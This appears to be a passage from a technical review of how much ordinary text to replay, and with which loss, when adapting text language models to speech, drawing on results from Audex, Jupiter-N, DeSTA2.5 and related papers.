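The closest measurements on a speech model suggest that a shift in probability towards new tokens is only part of the damage. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to transcribe LibriSpeech as the audio arrived, the first with two new timing tokens and the second with one. On ordinary text without audio, the timing tokens took 56% of the predicted probability in the first version and 77% in the second. Excluding those tokens lowered perplexity from about 229,000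 to 50,000 in the first version and from 483,000 to 47,000 in the second, but the original model's perplexity was 59. The models had therefore also become much worse at predicting ordinary words. Perplexity cannot show whether they had lost knowledge or only the ability to use it on input without audio.

### Why spoken answers depend on text knowledge

Replay also made the model much better at answering spoken questions. For spoken answers, Hsiao and colleagues transcribed the audio with Whisper and checked whether the transcript contained the correct answer.

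| Test | Training | Spoken question, written answer | Spoken question, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Questions | No replay | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA-Questions | Replay | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Web Questions | No replay | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Web Questions | Replay | 24.2 | 9.1 |
| TriviaQA | No replay | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | Replay | 25.2 | 11.1 |

The third-stage target explains much of the connection, because the model is trained to transcribe the question, write an answer and then speak it. The middle step is ordinary text question answering, so transcribing the question correctly does not help if the model can no longer retrieve the fact in text.

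Speech data cannot easily replace the knowledge a model learns from text. Cuervo and colleagues sorted text and speech collections into 64 subject areas and found that the speech was concentrated in a few, while the text covered a wide range. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, is unlikely to teach a model much of what it needs to answer trivia questions.

Retaining text knowledge is not enough for a model to answer spoken questions well. With replay, the model answered 66.4% of the written TriviaQA questions but only 25.2% of the spoken ones. Cuervo and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with milder forgetting. Misalignment between speech and text accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken tests. Forgetting accounted for 46% on its own, but added little once they controlled for misalignment.

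Accuracy drops further when the model produces audio. On LLaMA-Questions, the model trained with replay wrote the correct answer to 50.3% of spoken questions, but only 28.7% of its spoken answers contained the correct answer when transcribed by Whisper. Since the model writes its answer before speaking it, much of this gap must come from the conversion to speech or from Whisper's transcription.

### How much of the gain came from text

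The model trained without replay had nearly collapsed, so replay had a lot of lost performance to recover. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* reports a similar collapse, in which training on transcription alone cut a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average over eight text tests from 69.0% to 36.5% with full fine-tuning and to 33.4% with LoRA. But LLaMA-Omni lost only a few points on factual questions in its first speech stage, so developers whose speech training does less damage should not expect replay to add 50 or 60 points.

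Hsiao and colleagues also tried only one replay fraction, 0.5% per earlier dataset. It worked far better than no replay for this model, but they did not test whether a tenth as much would have protected the factual scores or whether more would have restored instruction following.

The choice of text may also have helped. The text replayed in the first two stages and the spoken questions in the third both came from Magpie-Air. For the spoken questions, Hsiao and colleagues removed topics such as maths and coding, then synthesised the audio. The replayed text therefore gave the model early practice with the kind of question it would later hear. This advantage is limited because the test questions came from other collections.

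More Magpie-Air text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The no-replay model also trained on written answers from Magpie-Air in the third stage, but it answered only 14.3% of the written LLaMA-Questions. Those written answers always followed a spoken prompt, so the low score may come from a lack of practice with entirely written requests, as with VoiceTextBlender's speech-only model.

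The spoken results are hard to attribute to text replay alone, mainly because the model also replayed earlier speech data. Replaying even a small sample of speech can preserve speech skills. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for 28 languages whose error rate in Spanish rose from 4.09% to 90.34% after fine-tuning on Ukrainian. With replay of 1,000 recordings per language, the Spanish error rate was 4.82%. In the Hsiao experiment, the third stage replayed transcription examples, and answering a spoken question starts with transcribing it. Better transcription may therefore account for part of the rise from 7.3% to 50.3%.

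This problem is less likely to affect the written scores, since practice at transcription should do little to help a model answer typed trivia questions. The first stage also replays only text, so a comparison at that point isolates its effect. But most of the damage came later, when the replayed samples mixed text with earlier speech tasks. Two more runs through all three stages, one replaying only text and one replaying only the earlier speech tasks, would separate the two effects.

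## How much text to mix in

Hsiao and colleagues preserved most of a model's factual knowledge with text that made up just under 0.5% of the examples in each stage. Text was an estimated 4% of the examples in VoiceTextBlender's training. Kong and colleagues settled on 69% text by token count for the last supervised stage of Audex. That was about 11% of the examples, which is the share comparable to the other two figures.

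### What a text share counts

A text share can also be measured in batches, as VoiceTextBlender's 0.15 probably is. *BuzzASR* (2026), which describes more than 100 single-language speech recognisers, reports a main mixture of one text-only batch for every transcription batch. Text is therefore 50% of the batches, but its share of tokens depends on how many tokens each batch holds.

Token shares also depend on how many tokens a model's designers choose to use for each second of sound. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes an Alibaba model for text, images, audio and video whose general audio encoder emits 6.25 vectors per second. The two Mistral speech models in *Voxtral* (2025) use 12.5. Audex takes in 25 vectors per second of sound but produces 50 tokens per second of speech and 200 per second of music or other non-speech sound. An hour of sound is therefore 22,500 tokens for Qwen3.8-Omni's encoder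 and 720,000 when Audex generates music.

A mix of a billion text tokens and a billion audio tokens has a text share of 50%, however much time the audio covers. The audio would last about 44,000 hours at Qwen3.8-Omni's token rate, but only about 5,600 hours at Audex's rate for spoken output. Voxtral suggests that at 12.5 vectors per second, each audio vector carries about as much information as a text token. If so, token shares are easiest to interpret near that rate.

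### One mixture, several shares

Kong and colleagues publish enough detail about Audex for readers to calculate the share of text in its training data in several ways. Its last supervised stage mixed every audio task with text-only examples of reasoning, coding, chat, long documents and tool use. The next table gives the size of each dataset and how many times the model trained on it.

| Data | Examples (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Passes | Examples drawn (millions) | Tokens drawn (billions) |
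|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 33 | 303.0 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 454.5 |
| Transcription and speech translation | 153 | 39.3 | 1 | 153 | 39.3 |
| Questions about audio | 49 | 29.9 | 2 | 98 | 59.8 |
| Speech synthesis | 147 | 81.0 | 1 | 147 | 81.0 |
| Generation of other sound | 12 | 24.7 | 1 | 12 | 24.7 |

The four audio rows add up to 410 million examples and 204.8 billion tokens, so the text shares are

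$$\text{by tokens: } \frac{454.5}{454.5 + 204.8} = 69\%$$

$$\text{by examples: } \frac{49.5}{49.5 + 410} = 11\%$$

The gap comes from length. An average text example has about 9,200 tokens, and an average audio example in this stage has about 500.

Neither share measures how strongly the text influenced the weights. Much of the audio is context, which carries no loss. Without those 85 billion tokens, text makes up about 79% of the rest. (The true share of predicted tokens is a little different, because written prompts carry no loss either.)

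The loss formula changes the balance again. Kong and colleagues weight each example by the square root of its length. If example *j* has *n*ⱼ predicted tokens with an average loss of *ℓ*ⱼ, the loss for a packed sequence of examples is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_j \sqrt{n_j}\;\ell_j}{\sum_j \sqrt{n_j}}$$

A written answer of 10,000 tokens therefore counts 10 times as much as a transcript of 100 tokens. It would count 100 times as much if every token had equal weight, and the two would count the same if every example did. Applying the formula to the average lengths gives text roughly 45% of the total weight, but this estimate is imprecise because lengths vary within each dataset and the formula applies to each packed sequence separately.

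| Way of counting | Text share in Audex's last supervised stage |
|---|---|
| Examples | 11% |
| Weight in the loss (rough estimate) | 45% |
| Tokens | 69% |
| Tokens, leaving out audio input | 79% |

All four figures describe the same training run. A developer who applied the 69% token share to examples would use far more text than Audex did, and one who applied the 11% example share to tokens would use far less.

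### What happened with less text

Kong and colleagues built Audex in stages, starting from a backbone that had already finished text-only SFT. In a warm-up, they trained only the adapter and the embeddings of the new audio tokens. They next trained the model to generate speech and other sound, and in the last stage they added transcription, translation and questions about audio. They also tried a shorter route that started from the base model before any SFT. After a warm-up, they trained that model on all the text and audio tasks at once.

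| Stage | Weights that train | Passes over the text | Audio-task tokens (billions) | Text share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Adapter and audio-token embeddings | 0.5 | 190 | 44% |
| Sound generation | Whole language model | 0.5 | 106 | 59% |
| All audio tasks | Language model and adapter | 1.5 | 205 | 69% |
| Single-stage alternative | Language model and adapter | 2.0 | 205 | 75% |

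In the stage with all audio tasks, scores on text tests fell considerably when text made up 56% of the mix, close to its share in the previous stage, but not when it made up 69%. If both runs made the same number of passes through the audio, the run with 56% text went through the text data about 0.9 times, compared with 1.5 times for the other.

Kong and colleagues suggest that 59% was enough one stage earlier because of the type of output. In sound generation, every audio task ends in audio tokens, so only the text-only examples train the model to write. Transcription, translation and questions about audio all end in text, so they compete more directly with the model's usual way of writing, and a larger share of ordinary text is needed to maintain it.

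The scores after each stage give this idea some support. In the stage after sound generation, training with 69% text prevented a general decline, but chat quality still dropped. The ArenaHard score fell from 67.7 to 59.4, while IFBench rose from 50.9 to 52.4 and MMLU-Redux from 85.5 to 86.3. The new audio tasks used short answers without written reasoning, which could have affected open-ended chat more than factual questions.

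But the comparison does not isolate the effect of output type, because the later stage had nearly twice as many audio-task tokens, used batches four times as large, and trained the adapter as well. Hsiao and colleagues found that speech synthesis did more damage than transcription, which seems to contradict the explanation.

The two results may be compatible, because Hsiao and colleagues measured the damage in a model trained without any replay. Synthesis may cause severe damage that a few text examples can easily correct, while competition between two styles of written answer may cause less damage at first but take more text to prevent.

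### A sudden drop in single-stage training

The single-stage run began with 75% text. Its text scores held up for about half of the training and then dropped sharply. Kong and colleagues resumed from a checkpoint before the drop with different random seeds, but the scores dropped again between 60% and 80% of the way through. They then restarted from the same checkpoint with 88% text and saw little or no decline.

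The step from 75% to 88% is larger than it looks. At 75%, the model sees three text tokens for every audio-task token, and at 88% it sees more than seven. If the audio passes stayed fixed for a whole run, 88% would require

$$\frac{0.88}{0.12} \times 204.8 \approx 1{,}502 \text{ billion text tokens}$$

$$\frac{1{,}502}{303} \approx 5 \text{ passes over the text}$$

instead of two. Keeping the text at two passes would mean cutting the audio by about 60%.

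Because the drop recurred, an unlucky batch order probably did not cause it. But the 88% run started halfway through, from a model already trained on the weaker mixture, so the experiment does not show what share would have worked from the beginning. It also does not test whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the drop at 75%. A lower rate prevented an early breakdown in the Chinese dialect experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, so it might have helped here too.

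The text also served different purposes in the 75% and 69% mixes. The single-stage model started without instruction tuning, so the text-only examples had to teach it to reason, chat and use tools while it was learning the audio tasks. The text was replay in the strict sense only in the multi-stage run, where the backbone had already been trained on the text data for 1.6 passes and the text examples mostly maintained what it knew.

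### What a high text share did not protect

The supervised columns below compare the two routes before any reinforcement learning. The last two columns compare the finished Audex with its finished text-only backbone, both of which were also trained with reinforcement learning on text.

| Test | Single-stage, supervised | Multi-stage, supervised | Audex, finished | Text backbone, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
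| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 90.5 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 79.8 |
| ArenaHard | 61.4 | 59.4 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| IFBench | 52.4 | 52.4 | 77.8 | 82.9 |
| AA-LCR (questions across long documents) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Retrieval from 256,000 tokens | 6.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Retrieval from 1 million tokens | 0.0 | 86.8 | 83.4 | 99.0 |

The two supervised models score similarly on most tests but differ widely on retrieval, which requires finding a piece of information hidden in a very long text. At 256,000 tokens, the multi-stage model succeeded 99.3% of the time and the single-stage model 6.0%. Kong and colleagues report that raising the text share to 88% did not solve the problem. They suspect that long texts and long recordings are too different for a base model to learn at the same time, whereas the multi-stage model already had its long-text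 skill and only had to keep it.

They conclude that the single-stage run broke the model's attention over long contexts. But the single-stage model scored slightly higher on AA-LCR, which uses sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, so the failure may begin above that length. The testing conditions also differed, since the models could reason in writing before answering on AA-LCR but not on the retrieval test.

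The text data may be part of the reason. Kong and colleagues removed text examples longer than 200,000 tokens, so none gave the model practice at 256,000. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because the multi-stage run also used it and kept the skill. But it illustrates that a text share measures how much text is in the mix, not which abilities that text exercises.

Even the multi-stage model lost some long-range retrieval. At 1 million tokens, nearly four times the length of its training sequences, the finished Audex scored 83.4, compared with 99.0 for the backbone. This is the largest gap in the table, followed by a 5.1-point gap on IFBench. Most of the other gaps are two points or less.

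The finished models also went through reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell from their scores how well the text share worked. Scores from just after the warm-up give a cleaner baseline, because the warm-up left every text weight unchanged. MMLU-Pro fell from 78.9 at that point to 78.1 after sound generation and 77.5 after the last supervised stage. The test has more than 12,000 questions, so the 1.4-point drop is probably real, but it is small for a model that had trained on more than 300 billion audio-task tokens since the warm-up.

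### The shares that other developers disclose

Most developers who publish a text share give it for pretraining, which here means continuing to train a text model on very large amounts of ordinary text and audio before any instruction tuning. The text is mostly documents rather than requests with good answers, so these shares are evidence about knowledge and language skill but provide little evidence about chat or refusals.

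In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained SpeLangy, an Apple model with 3.8 billion parameters, on 60% text-only data and 40% data that alternates between speech and text. The run covered about 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly a trillion of them from the text-only data. They took the ratio from earlier work on other multimodal models and did not test alternatives, so their results do not show that 60% is the right amount.

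Experiments by Udandarao and colleagues show that text scores can change while the text share stays fixed at 60%. With only web recordings in the speech part, the model scored 64.1% on MMLU. When synthetic spoken questions and answers replaced about a third of those recordings, it scored 66.2%. They suggest that the question-and-answer format helps with spoken questions, and it may have helped with written ones too. The alternating data also contains written passages, so the model saw more than 60% text.

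*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) compares models trained with 75%, 67% and 50% text tokens on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Cutting text from 75% to 67% raised the score on the spoken version from 40.2% to 41.3% and kept the written score high, at 49.7%. Cutting it further to 50% lowered the written score to 47.2% and didn't improve the spoken score. The written score of a baseline model with a different design also fell, from 47.1% with 67% text to 45.4% with 50%.

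This is evidence for a share of about two thirds, but only on one test of everyday reasoning. The written score may have fallen because the model learned less from text rather than because it forgot something. Another pretraining project, *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026), settled on just 5% text because its developers prioritized audio performance.

Several large systems use equal amounts of text and audio. Kimi-Audio's developers trained it on 585 billion tokens of each. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trained only the adapter, followed by three pretraining stages with 50% text. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same split for its main stage but not for the 600 billion tokens that followed. Alibaba's reports on the two generations before Qwen3.8-Omni, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical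 Report* (2026), also cover images and video.

The table gives shares of tokens for the main pretraining data, except where it names another stage or unit.

| Source | Text | Audio | Images and video | Text share | What the developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* | 0.57 trillion | 0.77 trillion | 0.92 trillion | 25% | Text and multimodal tasks |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | 0.92 trillion | 1.99 trillion | 1.38 trillion | 21% | Text and multimodal tasks |
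| *Qwen3.8-Omni* | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 42% | Multimodal and agent tasks; text described as comparable to similar-sized text models |
| *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* | 585 billion | 585 billion | None | 50% | Speech and audio tasks only |
| *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* | 628 billion | 628 billion | None | 50% | Speech and audio tasks only |
| *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* | 800 billion | 800 billion | None | 50% | Recognition, synthesis and live dialogue |
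| Udandarao and colleagues | About 1 trillion | About 0.7 trillion, including some text | None | 60% | 12 text tests and spoken questions |
| *Voxtral* | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed | Five text tests and speech tasks |
| *BuzzASR*, fine-tuning | Not given in tokens | Not given in tokens | None | 50% of batches | Speech recognition |
| Kong and colleagues, SFT | 455 billion | 205 billion, including transcripts | None | 69% | Text, speech and audio tasks |

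Equal shares of text and audio are common, but reports on models trained this way give little evidence that 50% text protects text abilities. The Step-Audio 2 report states that the model kept the text performance of its original backbone, yet its published benchmarks all involve speech or audio. Kimi-Audio's evaluation also lacks text-only benchmarks. Good answers to spoken questions are at best indirect evidence of text ability, because VoiceTextBlender's counterpart trained only on speech data followed spoken requests better than written ones.

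Voxtral, by contrast, reports a direct test of text abilities but not the share of text in the training mix. Its developers included text in pretraining to preserve those abilities. On five text benchmarks, the 24-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Mistral Small 3.1, the text model it was built on. They also compared the smaller version with Mistral Small 3.1, not with its own 3-billion-parameter backbone, so that result does not show how much of its text ability the smaller model kept.

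The three Alibaba models suggest that a larger share of text in pretraining goes with a smaller gap to text-only models. Text made up about a quarter of Qwen3-Omni's pretraining data, and Kong and colleagues list its AIME 2025 score as 73.7, against 85.0 for its text-only counterpart. They found larger gaps for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, whose family had the smallest text share of the three. It scored 38.4 on IFBench, while Qwen3.5, a text model of similar size, scored 70.2. Qwen3.8-Omni's developers doubled the text share to 42% and describe its text abilities as comparable to those of similar-sized text models.

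This comparison does not establish a dose-response relationship between text share and IFBench scores. The models have different backbones and went through different instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which strongly affect IFBench scores. Alibaba has not disclosed how Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash relates to the text model in the comparison. The pattern also doesn't hold for the total amount of text, since Qwen3.5-Omni trained on more text than Qwen3-Omni despite its lower text share.

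The share of text in pretraining also doesn't indicate the share in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For Kimi-Audio's SFT, the developers collected public text conversations and turned the users' messages into speech. They list the main parts of the SFT data as audio understanding, spoken conversation and spoken requests with written answers, none of which is text-only chat. The model may therefore have trained on over a trillion tokens that were half text, and then on very little text-only data in its last stage. Step-Audio 2's SFT data did include text-to-text conversations, but its developers do not say how many of the 4 billion SFT tokens came from them.

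### What changes the share a model needs

The amount of text to mix in depends first on which weights the audio training can change. In the VoiceTextBlender experiment, a frozen backbone needed no replay, but one trained with LoRA did. Audex trained the whole language model in the later stages, which could do more damage to its text abilities.

Adding more text cannot always make up for training embeddings that should have stayed frozen. In the warm-up, Kong and colleagues' recipe freezes the embeddings of ordinary text tokens, and the model scored 78.9 on MMLU-Pro. When they trained those embeddings too, it scored 71.2, and when they also increased the weight on text data, it scored 59.7. The learning rate may be partly responsible. In the published recipe, the warm-up's peak rate is 100 times that of the later stages, which is reasonable for new embeddings but could quickly damage existing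 ones.

StepAudio 2.5 also tried to reduce disruption to text when it introduced speech tokens, by training its router at a lower learning rate than the rest of the model. The router selects which of the backbone's many specialised subnetworks process each token. The paper reports no comparison run, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A mixture with too little text is more likely to fail in a longer training run. Audex's single-stage run with 75% text looked healthy only for the first half, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that 75% was enough. Hsiao and colleagues succeeded with 0.5%, but their training was much shorter. Their first two stages used 960 hours of recordings, while Audex's last supervised stage went through about 1.4 million hours of audio.

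The evidence that output type affects how much text is needed is weaker. Audex needed more text when its audio tasks began to require written answers, but several other things changed at the same time. Kong and colleagues could test their explanation by adding only transcription in one run and only more speech synthesis in another, keeping the number of tokens and the text share the same.

The number of stages matters partly because it determines which skills the model has when audio training begins. Audex's multi-stage route taught the backbone text skills first, and 69% text was then enough to maintain most of them. The single-stage route taught text and audio skills together, and 75% text was not enough. However, each added stage can also cause forgetting, so using more stages is not always safer.

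These factors interact, so no single ratio carries over from one model to another. A text share that works for LoRA training on short recordings may fail when the whole model is trained on a million hours of audio. The unit of measurement also makes shares hard to compare, because changing the audio encoder alters the share even if the examples stay the same. If Audex's encoder emitted 6.25 vectors per second instead of 25, its text share would rise from 69% to 76% with no added text.

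Developers can reuse Kong and colleagues' procedure more safely than the amount of text they used. They tested text abilities throughout training, kept earlier checkpoints, and when the scores fell, resumed from an earlier checkpoint with more text in the mix. This only catches losses that the tests measure. The single-stage model failed at long-range retrieval but scored slightly higher than the multi-stage model on MMLU-Pro, so that test would not have revealed the failure.

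## Which text to replay and which loss to use

Developers who build a speech model on an open-weight backbone usually cannot replay the backbone's instruction data, because its makers have not released that data. They have to choose a substitute, as Hsiao and colleagues did with Magpie-Air. The choice of text also affects the choice of loss, since a loss that works well on the backbone's own answers can harm the speech model when used on another model's answers.

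### Where the text can come from

The most direct choice is to sample from the backbone's original training data and replay the examples unchanged. This requires a backbone with published training data, such as Nemotron 3 Super, the 120-billion-parameter text model behind Jupiter-N. If the backbone later improved through reinforcement learning, the answers in that data may be worse than the ones it would give now, and replaying them could undo some of the improvement.

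Public data from a related model or a similar collection only needs to be downloaded. Cuervo and colleagues drew a third of the first-stage batches for their speech model SALAD from the SmolLM corpus, although their backbones came from the Qwen2.5 family. A speech model trained on such data can pick up another model's mistakes and style.

A developer can instead have the unmodified backbone write the answers. This requires a set of written requests and one round of generation before speech training starts. The requests are the weak point, because they determine which behaviour the answers cover. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write answers, not users' messages, so it may be unable to invent a representative set of requests. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text. The model wrote passages that resembled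 pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, the history of a fairy tale and some Python code. Such passages contain no conversation, so they may do little to protect chat behaviour.

The fourth option is to use the backbone's full output probabilities, which contain more information than a single stored answer. The text can come from any of the other sources. The developer has to either run the frozen original model beside the new one during training or store its predictions. Storing them for the 13.3 million tokens that Nemotron generated for Jupiter-N's synthetic replay set would take about 3.5 terabytes, with about 131,000 vocabulary entries per token at two bytes each. The two models must also split text into the same tokens.

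### Next-token loss and KL divergence

The text part of the joint objective can use either of two losses. Let *π* be the original model, *p*_θ the model in training, *x* a written prompt and *y* a stored response of *N* tokens. The next-token loss is the usual one, the average of −log *p*_θ over the stored tokens. The KL loss takes the divergence that Cuervo and colleagues use to measure forgetting and makes it a training objective. It compares the two models' probabilities for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

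$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has three words and the model has to choose the first word of a reply.

| Word | Probability in the original model | Probability after some speech training | Next-token loss if this word is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
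| Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

With natural logarithms, the KL loss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.28$$

The next-token loss depends on which word the original model happened to write. Averaged over its probabilities, it is

$$0.6(1.20) + 0.3(1.20) + 0.1(0.92) \approx 1.18$$

The difference of 0.90 is the entropy of the original model's prediction, which training cannot change. The same holds for whole responses:

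$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]}_{\text{constant}} + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The second term is the expected next-token loss, summed over the response, on text sampled from the original model. Only this term depends on *θ*, so the next-token loss on such samples differs from the KL objective by a constant on average, and the two have the same average gradient.

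Single samples are noisy, however. If the stored word is "No", next-token training makes "No" more likely, even though the model already overuses it. Its updates go in the right direction only when averaged over many samples, whereas those from the KL loss do so at every position.

The equivalence also requires sampling at temperature 1, so that the samples follow the original model's probabilities. Developers often use a lower temperature, which favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 0.05, the original model in the example would write "Yes" virtually every time. Training on those answers would teach the model to drop "Sure", which it previously produced 30% of the time.

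The equivalence does not hold at all for text from another model. If that model begins 80% of its replies with "Sure", next-token training pulls the speech model towards "Sure" even if it has forgotten nothing. The KL loss on the same text is zero for an unchanged model, because the text supplies only the context and the original model supplies the target. The KL target can also give any added speech tokens a probability of zero, which trains the model not to produce them in a written answer.

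### When self-generated replay works

The Verilog experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* tested these predictions on a text model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. They replayed either text the model had generated from the start token or substitute pretraining data from OLMo 3, a fully open model.

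The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting with both kinds of text. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. The researchers suggest this is because the model had to learn another new distribution in addition to Verilog. They attribute the difference between the two losses on self-generated text to the noisier gradient of the next-token loss and to small batches.

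Next-token loss did better in a smaller experiment with real pretraining data, where it was only slightly worse than KL loss. The researchers trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. KL loss gave the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The replay loss had a weight of 10, which strongly favoured keeping old behaviour.

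Replay stopped working when the model had no spare capacity. The researchers trained a model with 6 million parameters on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, then tried to improve its Spanish while using the KL loss to protect its English. Every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. In related tests, strong KL regularisation kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss within 100 passes through the data.

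This could matter for small speech models, because developers now train some small backbones on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But no one has shown that speech training has the same limit. Only the Verilog experiment used a model with a billion parameters, and it measured knowledge, not chat quality or refusals.

### Original and generated text in Jupiter-N

Jupiter-N shows how a developer can combine sources in a large text-only model. Locai Labs fine-tuned Nemotron with LoRA to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of a computer terminal. The mixture had nine datasets, and three of them were replay:

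| Replay data | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's answers to prompts from UltraChat, a public chat dataset | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Nemotron's longer reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 |
| Original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 |

Together they made up 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples averaged nearly 20,000 tokens each. Their share of the tokens used in training was higher if the terminal examples were cut to the training sequence length of 2,048. The generated answers came with and without written reasoning, so that the model would keep both modes.

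With reasoning off, Jupiter-N scored 41.8 on IFBench and Nemotron scored 37.4. With reasoning on, they scored 94.0 and 93.6 on GSM8K. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* attributes the lack of forgetting to replay, but it includes no 120-billion-parameter run without replay. The mixture also contained 20,000 Welsh translations from the same instruction-following collection, which may have helped.

Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron give weak evidence about whether replaying the generated text helps. IFEval fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without the generated text and to 88.2 with it, a difference of about 11 of the 541 requests. GSM8K fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without it and to 81.1 with it. Other settings also changed between these runs, so the differences can't be attributed to replay alone. Because IFEval was still below its starting score, the developer added original data to the final mixture.

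### Who writes the answers for speech training

In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied self-generation to the speech examples themselves. They turned each recording's labels into a written description of the words spoken and features such as emotion and pitch. They then gave the backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, this description with a randomly chosen written request, and used its answer as the training target for the recording. The dataset has about 5 million examples from 7,000 hours of audio.

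Every training prompt contains audio, so this is not text replay, and the main model keeps its backbone frozen. But Lu and colleagues also compared answers from different models, using the same 500,000 recordings and requests. The table gives the backbone's perplexity on those answers, the percentage of output constraints met on Speech-IFEval (instruction following), and accuracy on questions that combine a sound with general knowledge (last column).

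| Author of the answers | Backbone training | Perplexity | Instruction following | Sound and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Frozen | 1.61 | 91.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Frozen | 2.20 | 89.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Frozen | 3.54 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Gemma 3 12B | Frozen | 4.85 | 90.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | LoRA | 1.61 | 91.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 3.54 | 84.1 | 52.9 |

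The two LoRA runs are the most relevant to replay because they changed how the backbone behaves. Training on Qwen's answers lowered the model's instruction-following score by seven points compared with training on its own answers. Lu and colleagues argue that the LoRA weights mostly absorbed the other model's style. That fits the results, but perplexity alone does not predict the damage. Gemma's answers had higher perplexity than Qwen's, but only the run with Qwen's answers collapsed into repetitive or meaningless output. Answers from the larger Llama even improved the instruction-following score.

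The tests all involved audio, so they do not show how LoRA changed the answers to purely written requests. Lu and colleagues also generated the dataset's answers at a temperature of 0.05, so the dataset keeps the backbone's most likely answers but loses most of the variety in its responses.

### Adding text to speech distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another model's answers or probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, used it to repair an already trained speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. Their method first gives both models the same written request, then gives the speech model a synthetic recording of a request and the teacher the text. They used 22,456 text examples and 44,753 speech examples, with prompts from the public OpenOrca collection.

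For each kind of input, the loss combines next-token loss on an answer with a KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \lambda\tau^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The temperature *τ*, set to 2, flattens both models' probabilities so that unlikely words count for more. The weight *λ* on the KL term was 0.5. The table gives scores on VoiceBench, a set of voice-assistant tests that also exists in written form. The two distillation runs used next-token loss on the teacher's answers, without the KL term.

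| Training | Speech, overall | Speech, IFEval | Text, overall | Text, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 75.08 | 53.33 | 78.60 | 59.70 |
| Speech examples only | 75.66 | 53.56 | 78.95 | 57.50 |
| Text and speech examples | 77.19 | 58.40 | 79.86 | 61.60 |
| Text teacher | – | – | 82.81 | 71.15 |

Training on speech examples alone slightly raised the overall text score but lowered written instruction following. Adding text examples reversed that drop and raised spoken instruction following by nearly five points. The combined run also used 50% more examples, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Even then, the model closed only about 30% of its overall gap to the teacher on text.

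The source of the answers mattered more than the KL term. With speech examples alone, training on OpenOrca's own answers lowered the speech score from 75.08 to 71.25. Adding the KL term raised it to 74.40. The teacher's answers gave 75.66 without the KL term and 75.76 with it. Wang and colleagues do not report the same comparison for text examples or a run with text alone.

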